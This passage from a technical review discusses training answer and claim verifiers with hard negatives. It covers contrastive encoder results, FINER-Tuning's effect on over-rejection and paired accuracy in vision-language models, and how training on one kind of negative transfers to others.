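Here sim is the similarity of two answers. The loss reaches 0 once the similarity between the two correct answers is at least 0.2 higher than the similarity between a and the negative. Lowering both similarities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so making the encoder uniformly stricter does not reduce it. That may be an advantage over training a verifier on labels, where rejecting more examples can reduce the loss if most of the difficult ones are negatives.

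Hoche and colleagues compared four versions of the encoder. The hard negatives were wrong answers to the same question, and the random negatives were answers to other questions. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the resulting uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones. The average covers 18 combinations of models and datasets, including some with questions about images.

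| Encoder | Average | WebQuestions | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.679 | 0.554 | 0.705 |
| Trained without negatives | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.610 |
| Trained with random negatives | 0.705 | 0.618 | 0.697 |
| Trained with hard negatives | 0.759 | 0.741 | 0.741 |

Random negatives raised the average by 0.026, and hard negatives raised it by another 0.054. Hard negatives also did better than random ones on all six datasets and with all six models. As with rankers, a verifier can usually recognize a random negative by its topic alone, while a wrong answer to the same question often differs from the correct one only in the fact itself.

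The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on where a user sets the threshold for the uncertainty score, so a stricter threshold can't explain the gain. The evidence is still indirect, because the curve is based on that score rather than the encoder's output for a single pair of answers. Lower similarities across all pairs could also change the order of the uncertainty scores somewhat. The encoder gave a similarity of 0.975 to two phrasings of the answer "Paris" and 0.980 to two phrasings of "Madrid". These two pairs are a small sign that it did not just start treating every pair as different.

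### FINER-Tuning and over-rejection

In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that each include one false detail about an image. They then checked for over-rejection, which means that a model has become so cautious that it rejects things it should accept. If a picture shows a cat and a door frame, the question might ask about a cat and a pillar. These questions resemble written claims in which only the prominent part is supported. As Xiao and colleagues added correct details around the false one, the share of such questions that the model InternVL3.5-14B rejected fell from about 80% to about 20%.

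FINER-Tuning uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer a good answer to a bad one. The training data includes both true and false questions. The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers both the true and the false version correctly. Training raised InternVL3.5-14B's paired accuracy from 47.0% to 71.2% on questions about several relations between objects.

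A model that rejected everything would score zero on paired accuracy, but a threshold shift alone can still raise the score. If the invented verifier's errors on the two halves of a pair were independent, its paired accuracy would be 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. The stricter version, with the same d′, would score 0.70 × 0.81, or 57%. InternVL3.5-14B started out very lenient, so it could have gained a lot just by moving to a more balanced threshold. However, the benchmark also requires the model to choose the correct description from several options, so answering "no" more often isn't enough to do well. At least some of the gain probably comes from better discrimination.

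Xiao and colleagues tested for over-rejection by running four models on six general benchmarks, which cover skills such as reading text in images and interpreting charts. Of the 24 scores, 20 rose, three stayed the same and one fell, by 0.6 points. These scores suggest that general ability didn't suffer, but most of the tasks don't involve accepting or rejecting a description. POPE is more relevant because it consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so a large increase in false rejections would probably have lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points for all four models.

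A comparison of training methods on the smaller InternVL3.5-8B shows what over-rejection might look like. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on good answers. RePOPE is a corrected version of POPE.

| Training | Questions used | Paired accuracy, objects | Paired accuracy, relations | RePOPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74.2% | 49.8% | 91.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | False only | 47.4% | 53.8% | 69.1% |
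| Supervised fine-tuning | True and false | 37.5% | 55.2% | 92.2% |
| Preference optimization | False only | 75.8% | 52.4% | 93.1% |
| Preference optimization | True and false | 76.5% | 64.1% | 93.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning on false questions alone lowered RePOPE accuracy by 22 points, probably because the model learned to answer "no" too readily. Including true questions prevented the drop. Preference optimization avoided this problem even with false questions alone, but adding true ones still raised paired accuracy on relations by nearly 12 points. Xiao and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high for supervised fine-tuning, which could account for much of the drop, so these results don't prove that preference optimization is the better method.

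### Transfer to other kinds of negatives

A developer can't train on every kind of near miss, so it matters whether learning one kind helps with others. Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B on one type of question at a time, using the same number of examples for each. The "what" questions contain a false description that the model has to correct. For example, the model might be asked what the dog with yellow fur is standing under when the dog is brown. The table shows the change in paired accuracy, in percentage points.

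| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | +4.6 | +4.5 | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| Attributes | −2.9 | +4.8 | +7.0 | +1.0 |
| Relations | −5.0 | +1.1 | +16.9 | −1.4 |
| "What" questions | +1.7 | +3.4 | +5.2 | +21.0 |
| All four | +2.3 | +6.4 | +14.3 | +10.6 |

Of the 12 results on types the model had not trained on, nine improved and three got worse. The gains were usually much smaller than those on the trained type, especially for relations and "what" questions. Xiao and colleagues interpret the transfer as a more general pattern of rejection. The model could have become better at detecting false details or just more likely to answer no, and paired accuracy can't fully separate the two.

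The image-description verifier transferred less well. After training on gRefCOCO negatives alone, it missed about 40% of the same-category swaps, compared with about 10% for the version trained on ordinary swaps. Keeping the swaps in the training data prevented most of the extra misses. A developer who adds a new kind of hard negative should therefore keep the old negatives in the training data and test on both kinds.

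### Training text verifiers

Training has also had both effects on text verifiers. Qwen became better at separating sufficient from insufficient evidence after training on a balanced mixture of negatives, while the small Qwen3 model in *When Verification Fails* mainly became more likely to reject after training on compositional claims.

Training can also make a text verifier worse. *Veri-R1* (2025), which trains claim verifiers by reinforcement learning, found that supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at this task. The paper suggests that these models overfitted the training data, and that a model can become confidently wrong if its training data has too few borderline cases.

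Hard negatives are borderline cases in which the evidence doesn't support the claim. If all the supported examples are obvious, a verifier can do well in training just by becoming stricter and rejecting anything less than obvious. The training set therefore also needs difficult examples of real support, such as evidence that establishes the claim in different words or only when the verifier combines two sentences.
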